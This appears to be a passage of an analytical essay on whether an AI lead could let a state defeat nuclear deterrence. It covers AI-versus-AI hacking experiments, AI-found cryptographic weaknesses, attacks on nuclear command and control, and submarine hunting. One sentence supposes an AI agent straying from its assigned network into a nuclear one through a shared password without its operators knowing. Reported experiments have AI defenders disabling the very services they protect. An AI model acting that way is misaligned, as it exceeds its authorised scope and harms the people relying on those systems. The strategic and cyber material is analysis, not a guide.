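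People have heavily audited the code of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. One would expect this result near the bottom of the table, where the defender has already found nearly everything. But curl could also have deeper flaws that Mythos Preview wasn't good enough to find, in which case a better model might still break it. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, which have opposite implications for whether there is a threshold.

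Most software is nowhere near as clean. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Those patches help defenders, but their number also suggests that many more vulnerabilities remain.

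In the spring, people were still an important limit on how fast defenders could work. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) describes early users who had to direct the models and check the models' findings. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reports that Cisco's security chief, Anthony Grieco, told reporters Mythos helped experts scan code much faster and reduce false alarms. Fewer false alarms may matter more to defenders than skill at finding flaws, because engineers have to investigate every report before they change a product that millions of people use.

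### AI attackers against AI defenders

Researchers at Alias Robotics, a Spanish security company, and several partners have run three sets of experiments with AI on both sides.

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, staged 23 matches of 15 minutes each between two teams of AI agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each team protected a vulnerable machine while attacking the other team's identical one. Across the 46 team performances, teams patched at least one flaw in 25 and broke into the opponent's machine in 13, a statistically significant difference in favour of the defence. But teams patched a flaw while keeping their own services fully available in only 11, and in only 7 of those did they also suffer no intrusion. Neither figure differs significantly from the attackers' 13, though with so few matches the test could easily have missed a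 real difference.

Which side seems to be winning therefore depends on what counts as a successful defence, much as Slayton argued. The study does not measure how much having a stronger model helps, because both sides used the same model.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) comes closest to testing a strong attacker against a weak defender. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6, and the defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a much smaller model meant to run on a customer's own computers. In attacks on eight simulated networks, Opus captured 67 of 164 flags, the markers that prove a break-in, while alias2-mini captured none.

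| Network | No defender | Opus 4.6 defends | alias2-mini defends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 6 machines | 6 of 6 flags lost | None lost | None lost |
| Large, 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags lost | None lost | None lost |
| Military intelligence | All 16 machines lost | None lost | None lost |
| Technology company | 11 of 13 machines lost | 45 per cent fewer lost | 11 of 13 lost |

The weaker model, alias2-mini, defended as well as the stronger one, Opus, on three of the four networks. On the first two networks, this result is for a single defending agent with control of every machine, which cost between $1.31 and $6.41 for an hour-long session. When the agent was on only one machine, the attacker still took 4 of the 6 flags on the small network and at least 18 of the 30 on the large one. On the company network, alias2-mini detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus but failed to change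 exposed passwords and locked itself out. It did no better there than having no defender.

The zeros are less impressive than they look. On the large network, the defending agents stopped the attacker by making every server unreachable, which would also have halted a company's business or cut a military headquarters off from its forces. The defenders also had a full map of the network and administrators' passwords, and on the military and company networks they had a 30-minute head start. Knowing the network is a fair advantage, since real defenders have it too, but few of them get half an hour's warning of an attack. Alias Robotics also makes alias2-mini, so it has an interest in showing that a small model can defend well.

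Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic APTs*, ran 20 more contests on a company network and a military one, again with Opus 4.6 attacking and either a frontier or a smaller model defending. The attacker compromised the company network in all ten runs, taking over between 2 and 12 machines, but never compromised the military network in its ten runs. Changing the defender's model changed neither outcome, so network design mattered much more than which AI was defending.

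The time limit may explain part of this. Each contest lasted about six hours, but in earlier tests an unopposed attacker had needed about 48 hours to take over the military network and 4 hours to take over the company network. Balassone and colleagues think longer sessions would not have changed the results, because the attackers had run out of ideas and were repeating themselves. That may be true of Opus 4.6, but GPT-6 Astra typically needed more than 40 hours to beat Zero Energy, so it would probably have looked harmless too after six hours.

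In these experiments, the better AI attacker did not reliably beat weaker AI defenders, though it sometimes won on the more open and complicated networks. But the attacker was a model that completed only half of The Last Ones on average, and the defenders could do much worse against a model like GPT-6.2 Astra.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

Real attacks lagged behind the warnings. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, said that AI could transform both attack and defence within months. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported in September that software makers had since issued patches at record rates, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly through basic methods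 such as reusing exposed passwords.

In the same article, the NCSC's Dave Chismon argues that AI will help attackers more because defenders can't yet use it as freely. An attacker loses little if its software crashes someone else's server, but a hospital may have to cancel operations if its defensive software crashes one of its own. The experiments support Chismon on this point, since some of the AI defenders shut down the systems they were protecting.

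By 24 November, the NCSC had announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Attackers were combining automated tools, originally built for testing security, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. This made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the NCSC said they exploited no new weaknesses. In the agency's view, established security practices still work, but AI leaves less room for error in organizations that neglect the basics.

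Good practice may not stop a state with the best AI. The NCSC was describing detected attacks, in which the attackers mostly used ordinary tools on careless victims. A government with an unreleased model and a specific target would behave very differently, and its successes would be the least likely to be recorded. Zero Energy followed many good practices, but both Astra models still broke into it every time.

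The autumn attacks are better evidence for a different claim, that attackers don't need a lead. People using cheap open models broke into organizations that could have bought better AI than their attackers had. In an older example, the 2017 WannaCry attack disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. The American and British governments attributed it to North Korea, a country far behind both of them in computing. The attack used an exploit that had leaked from the US National Security Agency, and Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier. Attacks like these should be rare if only the size of the lead mattered.

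On the day AISI published its December results, the NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Its main advice, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), was to expose fewer systems to the internet and install patches within hours.

### What could give defenders a threshold

Patching in hours would help a lot. Suppose attackers learn of 12 serious flaws a year in a system, at random times, and the defender takes 30 days to close each one. The chance that at least one flaw is open at any moment is about 63 per cent. If the defender takes a day, the chance falls to about 3 per cent. But if AI also lets attackers find flaws ten times as often, the chance is about 28 per cent even with patching within a day. To keep the chance from rising, the defender has to speed up patching as much as attackers speed up finding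 flaws, which makes this part of the contest relative.

AI can write a patch in minutes, but many organizations can't install one within a day. The controllers in power stations and factories often run for decades, and some of their manufacturers no longer exist. A military operator may have to retest an entire system before changing one line of its software, and someone still has to judge whether the patch could, for example, ground an aircraft.

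Formal verification avoids the race by removing whole classes of flaws at once. Programmers write a mathematical specification of what the software should do, then prove that the code meets it, with a computer checking every step. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. It has about 8,700 lines of C code, and its developers spent roughly 20 person-years on the main proof, which they finished in 2009. In a later DARPA project, engineers used seL4 in an unmanned helicopter and gave professional hackers control of one part of its computer. The hackers couldn't reach the flight controls from there.

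Twenty person-years for 8,700 lines was far too much work for most software, but AI is now very good at writing proofs that a computer can check, so the human effort required should fall steeply. If it does, AI would help defenders build something close to the one-time pad, a protection that attackers can't overcome by becoming more capable. But a proof covers only what its authors put into it. It assumes that the chip works as described and that the specification correctly describes what the software should do. If the software relies on encryption, the proof usually also assumes that the encryption is sound, which is a less safe assumption now that AI has found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography.

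Isolating a network is a cheaper and much older defense. Nearly everyone who attacked British organizations in the autumn would be unable to reach a network with no internet connection, but a determined state could. The American and Israeli software known as Stuxnet infected Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz even though the plant had no internet connection, probably because somebody carried it in. Isolated systems still need updates, spare parts and people, and each of these gives an attacker an opening.

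A defender's last resort is equipment that works without computers. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The utilities restored power within hours, partly because their staff could drive to the substations and work the switches by hand. Better attack software would not have stopped the staff from doing this. Many newer grids have less manual equipment and fewer people who know how to use it, so modernization may have weakened this defense.

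Each of these defences works best on a system that is small, changes slowly and has an owner willing to put up with inconvenience. A state could plausibly secure a few vital systems so well that a better attacker would gain little, while a lead in AI would still be very useful against its ministries, hospitals and power companies. Whether nuclear command systems are among those few is a separate question. Their age can make them hard to patch but also hard for an attacker to reach.

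### From access to military effect

Getting into a network is usually only the beginning of a military operation. AISI counted a run as a success when the model had compromised the simulated company. The range couldn't show whether the model would have escaped detection, kept its access or done damage on a live network.

Slayton argues that the attacker's advantages decline when the target is physical infrastructure. Her main case is Stuxnet, which damaged centrifuges at Natanz in 2009 and 2010. It probably destroyed about a thousand of them, but Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium. She estimates that the operation probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran. They had to learn in detail how specific machines worked, which took more than skill at breaking into computers. AI may make this much cheaper, since a model can read every manual and simulate the equipment, but the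 attackers would still need to find out what Iran had installed.

Military operations also need a cyberattack to take effect at the right time. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network that the Ukrainian military used. The attack was extremely well timed, but Ukraine's forces had other ways to communicate, and Russia still failed to take Kyiv.

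An attacker that wants to strike on a particular day has to break in beforehand and wait. If the defender has a 5 per cent chance of discovering the intrusion each month, the attacker has only about a 54 per cent chance of still having access after a year. The attacker may also not know it has lost access, because the defender might leave the compromised machine running and use it to feed the attacker false information. Testing the attack would show whether it still works, but would also alert the defender.

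Cheap AI attackers could partly make up for lost access by breaking in again. At $168 an attempt, a thousand attempts would cost $168,000, less than a tenth of the price of a cruise missile. Each operation used to take a team of specialists months or years. But every attempt also gives the defender another chance to notice something, and a state that catches an intruder in its most important military networks will search them much more carefully.

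Some cyberattacks need to work only briefly. Stuxnet had to hold back an industry for years to count as a success, but an attacker trying to prevent nuclear retaliation might only need to delay a launch order until its own missiles had landed, which could take less than half an hour.

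## Whether AI could disable nuclear command and control

A half-hour delay might save an attacker from missiles in silos, but it would do little about a submarine at sea, whose crew can wait for weeks. The attacker would have to find the submarine or keep it cut off the whole time. If the victim's engineers had a 10 per cent chance each day of restoring contact, their chance of succeeding within thirty days would be about 96 per cent. The potential effect of an attack on command and control therefore depends on which weapons the victim relies on, and China relies mostly on silos and mobile launchers.

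### What the system has to do

Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who led Project Maven in its early years, lists five functions of the American system in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025). The last column of the table adds an example of how someone might attack each one.

| Function | What it involves | Possible attack |
|---|---|---|
| Situation monitoring | Watching for attacks and tracking forces and targets | Hide real missiles or show false ones |
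| Planning | Writing and changing plans for using the weapons | Steal or alter the plans |
| Decision-making | Assessing the situation and consulting on what to do | Mislead or kill the people involved |
| Force direction | Carrying out decisions to launch, stop or disable weapons | Block or forge the order |
| Force management | Assigning, training, maintaining and supplying the forces | Tamper with spare parts or software updates |

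Blocking force direction would do the most damage, because missiles that never receive a launch order are useless however many survive. Something similar happened on a small scale in October 2010, when a badly fitted circuit card cut off launch crews at a base in Wyoming from normal contact with 50 nuclear missiles for most of an hour. The missiles themselves were fine. But the fault affected only a ninth of America's land-based missiles and none of its submarines or bombers, and the Air Force said it could still have sent the launch command to the 50 from an aircraft.

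### False alarms and missing warnings

An attacker hoping to escape retaliation would want to hide real missiles, not create a false alarm that might provoke the launch it fears. To hide them from the United States, it would have to defeat two kinds of sensor. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines soon after launch, and ground radars detect the missile or its warheads later, once they rise above the horizon. The two rely on different physics and separate equipment, so exploiting a flaw in one may not help the attacker evade the other.

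American officers relied on this independence in November 1979, when their computers showed a massive Soviet attack because a training scenario had got into the live system. They checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack. The same check would help against forged data, unless the forger had reached both sets of sensors.

AI might make it easier to deceive the people who interpret the data. Shanahan expects adversaries to use faked audio and video of political and military leaders, and disinformation tailored to manipulate the indicators that warn of an attack. A congressional primer, *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Modernization* (2020), lists "decision-making conferencing", the calls on which leaders consult, as one of the system's functions. An AI could imitate a general's voice on such a call, but it would first have to get onto a protected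 line. The imitation could waste several minutes, but it would not be enough to issue an order, because the president confirms his identity with a printed code.

Shanahan is more worried about software outside the nuclear system. Suppose an analyst uses an image-recognition model to look for signs that a rival is preparing its missiles, and the rival has corrupted the model so that it misses those signs. The analyst's report could reassure the president even though nobody has tampered with an NC3 computer, and the president might not know that AI was involved. People under extreme stress also tend to trust machines too much, so an officer may accept a screen that shows no threat without checking it.

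Even complete success here would defeat only a plan to launch on warning. The victim would learn about the attack when the first warheads exploded, and any surviving forces could still retaliate if an order reached them.

### Cutting every path to the weapons

The United States has several ways to send that order. The analyst Jeffrey Larsen lists land lines, satellite links and radios, along with fixed and mobile command posts. Aircraft can reach submerged submarines by very-low-frequency radio, using a wire antenna several kilometres long. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Defense Department requested $1.2 billion in the 2026 fiscal year to modernize this relay mission, and the Navy is upgrading its current aircraft so they can fly until 2038.

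An attacker has to cut all of these paths. If there are five independent paths and it has a 90 per cent chance of cutting each, it has only a 59 per cent chance of cutting them all. To raise that to 99 per cent, it would need about a 99.8 per cent chance against each path. But if the paths share a component, such as the same model of router, one flaw might be enough to cut all five, and AI can search thousands of systems for a shared flaw far more cheaply than people can.

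The age and variety of American NC3 systems help protect them from an AI attack. Shanahan notes that the Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate systems. General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, called the architecture "robust, resilient, and ancient". *Nuclear C3 Upgrade Tops Modernization Priority List*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that parts of it date from the 1960s. Until 2019, one system for sending emergency messages to nuclear forces stored its data on eight-inch floppy disks. An AI could learn how such a computer works from old manuals, but it would still need a way to access the computer.

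Modernization could weaken this protection. The United States has good reasons to replace the old machines, which are becoming unreliable and hard to repair, but newer equipment tends to share chips, software and network standards. A designer could keep some paths different from the rest, but this would require maintaining several kinds of equipment for the same job.

An attacker could also jam military links instead of breaking into them. According to a CSIS primer, these links resist jamming partly by hopping between frequencies. A good system generates the pattern of hops from a secret key, so a jammer with better AI can't predict the next frequency unless it also breaks the cipher. A jammer with enough power can still drown out the whole band if it is close enough, but that depends more on its transmitters than on its AI.

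Satellites are the most exposed part of the system, because everyone can see where they are and only a few of them carry the most protected traffic. *Modernizing Space-Based Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (Hays and Mineiro, 2024) quotes General Chance Saltzman, the head of the US Space Force, asking how many satellites an enemy would have to shoot down if nuclear command were spread across 400 of them. Spreading it this way is a very good defence against missiles but a weaker one against hackers, because 400 identical satellites may all have the same flaw. Russia's attack on Ukraine's satellite modems spread so widely for much the same reason. For an attacker with better AI, the fleet's software and ground stations would be more promising targets than the satellites themselves. If the attack succeeded, the victim would still have its land lines and low-frequency radio.

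### HAWK, AES and the December warnings

Encryption hides the contents of messages sent over nuclear command and control links and lets recipients check that the messages are genuine. Both protections usually rely on a kind of mathematics that AI became very good at in 2026.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported two new attacks by Claude Mythos Preview. One was on HAWK, a method of signing digital messages that was a candidate for a future American standard and had survived two years of expert review. The model worked for about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000, and found an unexploited symmetry in HAWK's mathematical structure. For the smallest version, this cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to break, and nobody had put HAWK into service.

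The other attack was on AES, the most widely used cipher for parties who already share a secret key. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, and the version with a 128-bit key has 10. The model made the previous best attack on a weakened version with 7 rounds between 200 and 800 times faster. But the attacker would still need the target to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing, which would take more than a quadrillion years at a billion messages a second. National Security Agency guidance (NSA, 2024) requires AES with a 256-bit key, which has 14 rounds, for the most secret American traffic.

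Neither result threatens a nuclear link. They are better evidence of how fast AI is improving, since Anthropic says that a year earlier language models couldn't break even the most basic ciphers. It also warns that many ciphers in use have had less scrutiny than they deserve. This may be true of some military ciphers, which governments keep secret and few outsiders have tested. But an attacker must learn how a secret cipher works before its AI can look for flaws.

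The December findings are more serious, and the public knows much less about them. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms, but said the flaws lie in the underlying mathematics, pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the new post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand both quantum and ordinary computers. Both companies are moving their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

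On 2 December ONCD, NSA and CISA, the American agencies that handle cyber policy, codes and civilian cyber defence, said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but that these did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". The same day NSA (2026) told the owners of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum methods. Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds* that these systems include the government's most sensitive classified and military networks.

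Cryptographers have tried to work out what the companies found. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, notes that the NSA told operators to look for 256-bit elliptic curves, a common method for agreeing keys and signing messages, but did not list RSA, the older method based on factoring. He infers that AI has probably broken or badly weakened those curves. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) reads the list the same way and adds that AI has apparently made no progress on factoring. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already required larger curves or long RSA keys, so the list might have looked the same without any new attack. Hurst seems right about the list, but Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier has heard from a reliable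 source that one of the 256-bit curves was "broken", a word cryptographers also use when an attack is impractical.

If Valsorda is right, the weakness is in public-key methods, which let two parties communicate securely without having met. Nuclear forces don't need that convenience, because a military can deliver secret keys by hand to every submarine and command post and then use AES or a similar cipher. A weakness in elliptic curves wouldn't affect such a link. The NSA has said, in answers that wolfSSL quotes, that keys shared in advance may protect against quantum computers, though the details can be complicated. American launch crews also compare the code in an order with sealed codes in a locked safe. A random code printed on a card, like a one-time pad, has no underlying mathematical problem for an AI to solve.

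Governments don't publish which ciphers their nuclear links use, so nobody outside them can say how many links work like this. The NSA's public list is a poor guide, because the agency's April 2024 guidance (NSA) leaves "high-grade" equipment to separate military instructions.

A broken cipher also wouldn't stop an order from arriving. It would let the attacker read messages, including old ones it had recorded, and these might reveal plans, procedures or the locations of units. The NSA says adversaries are already storing encrypted traffic to decrypt later. Plans from years ago would be of limited use in a first strike, but a description of how commanders send launch orders might stay accurate for decades.

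Forged signatures are the most plausible way for a mathematical weakness to disable the weapons' control systems. Many devices accept a software update only if it carries a valid digital signature. An attacker who could forge one might make a malicious update look genuine and have the victim's own technicians install it. The attacker would still have to get the update to the equipment and know that the equipment checks signatures with a vulnerable method. The NSA warns that some equipment can't easily change how it checks signatures, so the owner may have to replace the hardware.

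Protection will improve gradually as states replace their equipment. According to slides that Stern (2026) presented in March, all equipment on American national security systems should be able to use quantum-resistant methods by 2030, and all those systems should be using them by 2031. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that a first deadline falls on 1 January. Until the change is complete, anyone who knows about a weakness has an advantage over those who don't. That advantage will then disappear, unless AI finds flaws in the new standards too.

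For now the United States has the lead. China's published standard for elliptic-curve cryptography, SM2, uses a 256-bit curve, so an attack of the kind Valsorda suspects might work on it. But Chinese law reserves separate, secret classes of cryptography for state secrets, and China's nuclear orders presumably use those. Anthropic and OpenAI point out that laboratories outside the United States are doing this research too.

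### Killing the leadership

An attacker could kill the people with the authority to use the equipment instead of attacking the equipment itself. AI would help find them by combining phone records, camera footage and the movements of their drivers and bodyguards. Israel killed the heads of Iran's armed forces, its Revolutionary Guards and the Guards' missile force on the first day of its attack in June 2025. Iran still fired ballistic missiles at Israel that night, though it might have fired more if those commanders had lived. The supreme leader survived, so this was not a complete test of whether killing leaders prevents retaliation.

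States prepare for the loss of their leaders in different ways. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower authorized some senior American commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack kept them from reaching him. Delegating authority makes killing the president much less useful to an attacker, but it also means more people could start a nuclear war by mistake. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law goes further and provides for an automatic strike if an attack endangers its command system.

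Britain's arrangement is the hardest for an AI to interfere with. Each new prime minister writes by hand to the commanders of the four missile submarines, one of which is always at sea, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed the British government. The letter stays in a safe on board, where no hacker can reach it, and the crew can fire without a code from the shore. Nobody else knows what the letter says, so an attacker can't count on restraint. Cutting communications with the submarine could backfire, because prolonged silence from London is one of the signs that would lead the commander to open the safe.

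China has published no comparable arrangement, and its leaders have traditionally kept very tight control over their nuclear weapons. An attack on the leadership and its communications therefore seems more likely to work against China than against Britain. China could change this fairly easily if it became worried enough, because leaving written orders, as Britain does, doesn't require a lead in AI.

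### An attack nobody can rehearse

Any of these attacks has to work the first time, against every part of the system that matters, and the attacker can't test it beforehand without showing the victim what to fix. Better AI can reduce this problem but probably can't remove it.

An AI could build a detailed simulation of the enemy's network and attack that instead. Suppose the attack succeeds 99 times out of 100 in the simulation, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the simulation contains an important error, in which case the real attack would work only half the time. The true chance of failure is then nearly 6 per cent. Most of that comes from the possible error, so running the simulation more times wouldn't help. By Brodie's reasoning, even a 1 per cent risk can be enough to deter.

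Simulating the system accurately would be extremely difficult. Shanahan says that no existing model or simulation can capture the whole American system in a real crisis, and he was writing about simulation by the United States itself, which has the wiring diagrams. The system also changes when a crisis begins. Command aircraft take off, commanders issue new codes, and radios may switch to modes reserved for wartime, which no spy has heard in use.

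A patient intruder has some ways around this. If it already has hidden access, it can learn from accidents it didn't cause, for example by watching which backup links engineers turn to when a cable fails. It can also test individual tools on its own copies of the victim's equipment. It would learn a lot about each part this way, but much less about whether all of them would fail in the same half-hour.

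Andrew Fishberg argues in *On the Horizon* (Ahmed, Badu and colleagues, 2025), a CSIS collection, that average performance isn't good enough for AI in NC3 because decision-makers need assurances about the worst case. An attacker needs much the same assurance. If the worst case is that two submarines receive their orders, an American president would have to risk retaliation by perhaps dozens of warheads based on an AI's estimate, with no earlier attack of this kind to show whether such estimates can be trusted. In 1962, Kennedy chose not to attack even though he had a twenty-to-one lead in weapons that he knew worked.

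This is a good reason to doubt that AI could remove the deterrent floor by disabling command and control alone, at least for a state with submarines at sea and several ways to reach them. It is a weaker reason for a state with a few dozen land-based missiles and one centralized network. Against such a state, an attacker could combine hacking with ordinary strikes, and might need the network to fail for only a few minutes.

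### Entanglement

The victim, meanwhile, may not know what an attack is for. Many command systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces. Acton calls this entanglement and warns that an attack on such a system in a conventional war may look like preparation for a nuclear strike.

The satellites that would warn Washington of a nuclear attack can also detect conventional missiles at launch and help American defences intercept them. In a war over Taiwan, China might disable those satellites to help its conventional missiles get through. An American president could mistake this for an attempt to blind the United States before a nuclear attack. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review listed attacks on warning or command systems among those that might lead the United States to use nuclear weapons.

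An American cyberattack on China could create the same danger. China's DF-26 missile can carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and American commanders would badly want to stop conventionally armed DF-26s from hitting their ships. If American hackers broke into the network that controls DF-26 units, Chinese officers might reasonably think the real target was China's nuclear force. Shanahan says conventional and nuclear systems are even more mixed together in some other nuclear states than in the United States.

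Cyberattacks make the confusion worse because spying and sabotage begin in the same way. An intruder who can read messages usually has much of the access needed to block them. A state can at least see that a satellite has stopped working, but when it discovers an intruder in a command network, it has to guess what the intruder meant to do and whether there are others it hasn't found. A Sandia National Laboratories paper, *Arms Control Opportunities for Inherently Safe and Secure Nuclear Command, Control*, quotes an American advisory board's warning that a cyberattack could cause the military to lose its "trust in the information and ability to control" its own forces. A state could lose that trust even if the intruder had no chance of stopping a launch.

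AI is likely to make such discoveries more common, since it lets states attempt many more intrusions. It could also cause intrusions that no government ordered. An AI agent instructed to map a conventional air-defence network might use a shared password to enter a nuclear one, and its operators might not learn of this until the other side had noticed. Keeping nuclear networks separate would reduce the risk of such accidents, but it would be expensive and would show a deliberate attacker which network to target.

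## Whether AI could find and destroy hidden nuclear forces

If an attacker can't count on silencing a rival's nuclear forces, it has to destroy them before they launch. Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argued in AI Frontiers in June 2026 that a large lead in AI could make this possible. He covered the engineering in much more detail in an earlier essay. He expects the opportunity to arise in the mid-2030s and thinks only the United States and China could plausibly take it.

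Pimpale lists six things that a disarming strike has to achieve at the same time:

1. Stop the victim from launching on warning, either by disabling its warning system or by using weapons that arrive too quickly.
2. Find and destroy its submarines.
3. Find and destroy its mobile launchers.
4. Destroy all its silos.
5. Intercept whatever missiles survive.
6. Overcome the nuclear taboo, the deep reluctance of leaders to use nuclear weapons at all.

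In his view, cost rather than physics has stopped states from doing all this. AI would lower the cost by taking over most of the design, testing and paperwork that make satellites and missiles expensive. The argument therefore requires AI that can do an engineer's job cheaply, rather than superintelligence, and a rival that doesn't have such AI.

Pimpale thinks a surprise attack in peacetime would be easiest, because Chinese and Russian mobile launchers are then in garrisons, bombers are on known airfields and most submarines are in port. The attacker would have to find only the few submarines at sea and hit everything else quickly. But several branches of the attacker's armed forces would need months to prepare. If the victim noticed, it could send out its launchers and submarines, making the attack much harder.

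### The price of an interceptor

The economic part of the argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to counter each dollar the other spends on weapons. Suppose a state buys 500 more missiles at $1 million each, and its rival buys one interceptor per missile.

| Price of an interceptor | Cost of stopping 500 missiles | Cost per dollar spent on missiles |
|---|---|---|
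| $10 million | $5 billion | $10 |
| $1 million | $500 million | $1 |
| $100,000 | $50 million | 10 cents |

AI Frontiers gives the top and bottom prices. At $10 million, a state building missile defences loses a spending race with its rival, while at $100,000 it wins easily. Moving from the top price to the bottom one requires a hundredfold fall, but the article predicts only that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper. That would bring the price down to the middle row, where the two sides are evenly matched.

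Even a tenfold cost reduction is ambitious. Pimpale supports the prediction with the financial accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development made up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 per cent. He thinks AI could do most of this work. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent went on building and launching rockets. If AI made everything else free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach a factor of ten, AI would also have to cut the cost of building and launching by 70 to 80 per cent. Some of that cost is engineers' pay, and some components are expensive mainly because of the testing behind them. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. But much of the rest is assembly work and materials,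 which would be harder to make cheaper.

The table is also based on one interceptor stopping one missile. According to Pimpale, the 44 interceptors that now defend the United States each have about a 55 per cent chance of hitting a warhead. Firing four at each warhead raises the chance to 96 per cent. If a missile releases three warheads and nine convincing decoys, firing four at each of the 12 objects takes 48 interceptors. Even at $100,000 each, these would cost $4.8 million, so the $1 million missile would again be cheaper than the defence against it. AI that could reliably tell warheads from decoys would therefore be worth at least as much as AI that made interceptors cheaper.

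The rival's prices may not stay at $1 million either. If its AI is a year or two behind, its missiles should get cheaper a year or two later, and the cost advantage would last only that long.

### Searching the sea

Submarines are the hardest targets because seawater blocks nearly all the signals used to search above water. Radar is almost useless underwater, and only low-frequency sound travels far. Modern submarines are also extremely quiet. In February 2009, a British and a French nuclear-missile submarine collided in the Atlantic.

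Pimpale reviews the ways of finding them and concludes that none would be decisive alone:

| Method | Main limits | What AI could improve |
|---|---|---|
| Listening for engines and propellers | The ocean's own noise | Picking fainter patterns out of the noise |
| Sending out sound and listening for echoes | A range of perhaps 50 to 100 km, and the sound reveals the searcher | Recognizing a submarine's echo |
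| Magnetic sensors | The signal weakens with the cube of distance | Cleaning up signals and combining many sensors |
| Radar satellites that look for wakes | Slow, deep submarines leave little trace, and ice hides them | Models of how a submarine disturbs the surface |
| Laser satellites | A depth of about 200 metres, with no view through cloud or ice | Detecting fainter reflections |
| Underwater drones | Power supply, noise and small sensors | Navigating and making decisions alone |

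He is also interested in neutrinos, particles emitted by a submarine's reactor that no shield can stop. They pass through detectors almost as easily, so one of the best-known detectors contains 50,000 tons of water. A speculative quantum effect might make detectors far smaller, but nobody knows whether it is physically possible.

Even a large improvement in the magnetic sensors can achieve little. Pimpale describes a Chinese device from 2017 that might detect a submarine 6 kilometres away. Each device could cover about 113 square kilometres, so searching ten million square miles of ocean would take about 230,000. Because of the cube law, making the sensor ten times more sensitive would only slightly more than double its range, so the search would still need about 50,000. China's submarines stay in smaller areas near home, but Chinese ships and aircraft guard those waters and would attack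 or remove the sensors.

Drones that follow submarines look more promising, because they can wait near the port and don't have to search the ocean. AI would help a lot, since the drone must make its own decisions for weeks. But the drone also has to keep up with a nuclear-powered submarine quietly, using only the power it can carry. The submarine's captain can check for a follower by passing close to friendly warships or sensors, a manoeuvre the Soviet navy called "delousing".

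The attacker also has to act quickly on what it finds. By Pimpale's figures, a one-megaton nuclear depth charge would destroy a submarine within about 3.6 kilometres. A submarine moving at 5 knots covers that distance in 23 minutes, which is less time than a long-range missile takes to arrive.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani told the 80,000 Hours podcast that they expect submarines to stay hard to find. Winter-Levy cited a recent study by Tom Stefanick, who thinks missile submarines will probably remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond. Pimpale accepts that Stefanick may be right about technology that both sides share, but thinks AI is different because it might put one side many years ahead. He estimates that a state with a sufficient lead could build a useful surveillance network in two to four years.

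### Four submarines

Suppose a state has four submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker destroys all four only 66 per cent of the time. With a 99 per cent chance against each, it destroys all four 96 per cent of the time.

In the other 4 per cent of cases, at least one submarine survives, and a Chinese submarine can carry 12 missiles. By Brodie's reasoning, this risk would deter an attacker that values what it would lose at more than 25 times what it hopes to gain. To reduce the risk to one in a thousand, the attacker would need a 99.975 per cent chance of finding and destroying each submarine. Nobody has come close to this in any submarine hunting, including the American tracking of Soviet submarines during the Cold War.

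The calculation treats the hunt for each submarine as independent of the others. That is reasonable if a different vessel is trailing each one, because losing track of one doesn't help the other three escape. But it would be badly wrong if all four hunts relied on one new sensor. A satellite that can detect the wake of one Chinese submarine can probably detect the wakes of others of the same class. Suppose the sensor has a 90 per cent chance of finding all four submarines and a 10 per cent chance of finding none. The attacker still has a 90 per cent chance against each submarine, but its chance of destroying all four rises from 66 to 90 per cent.

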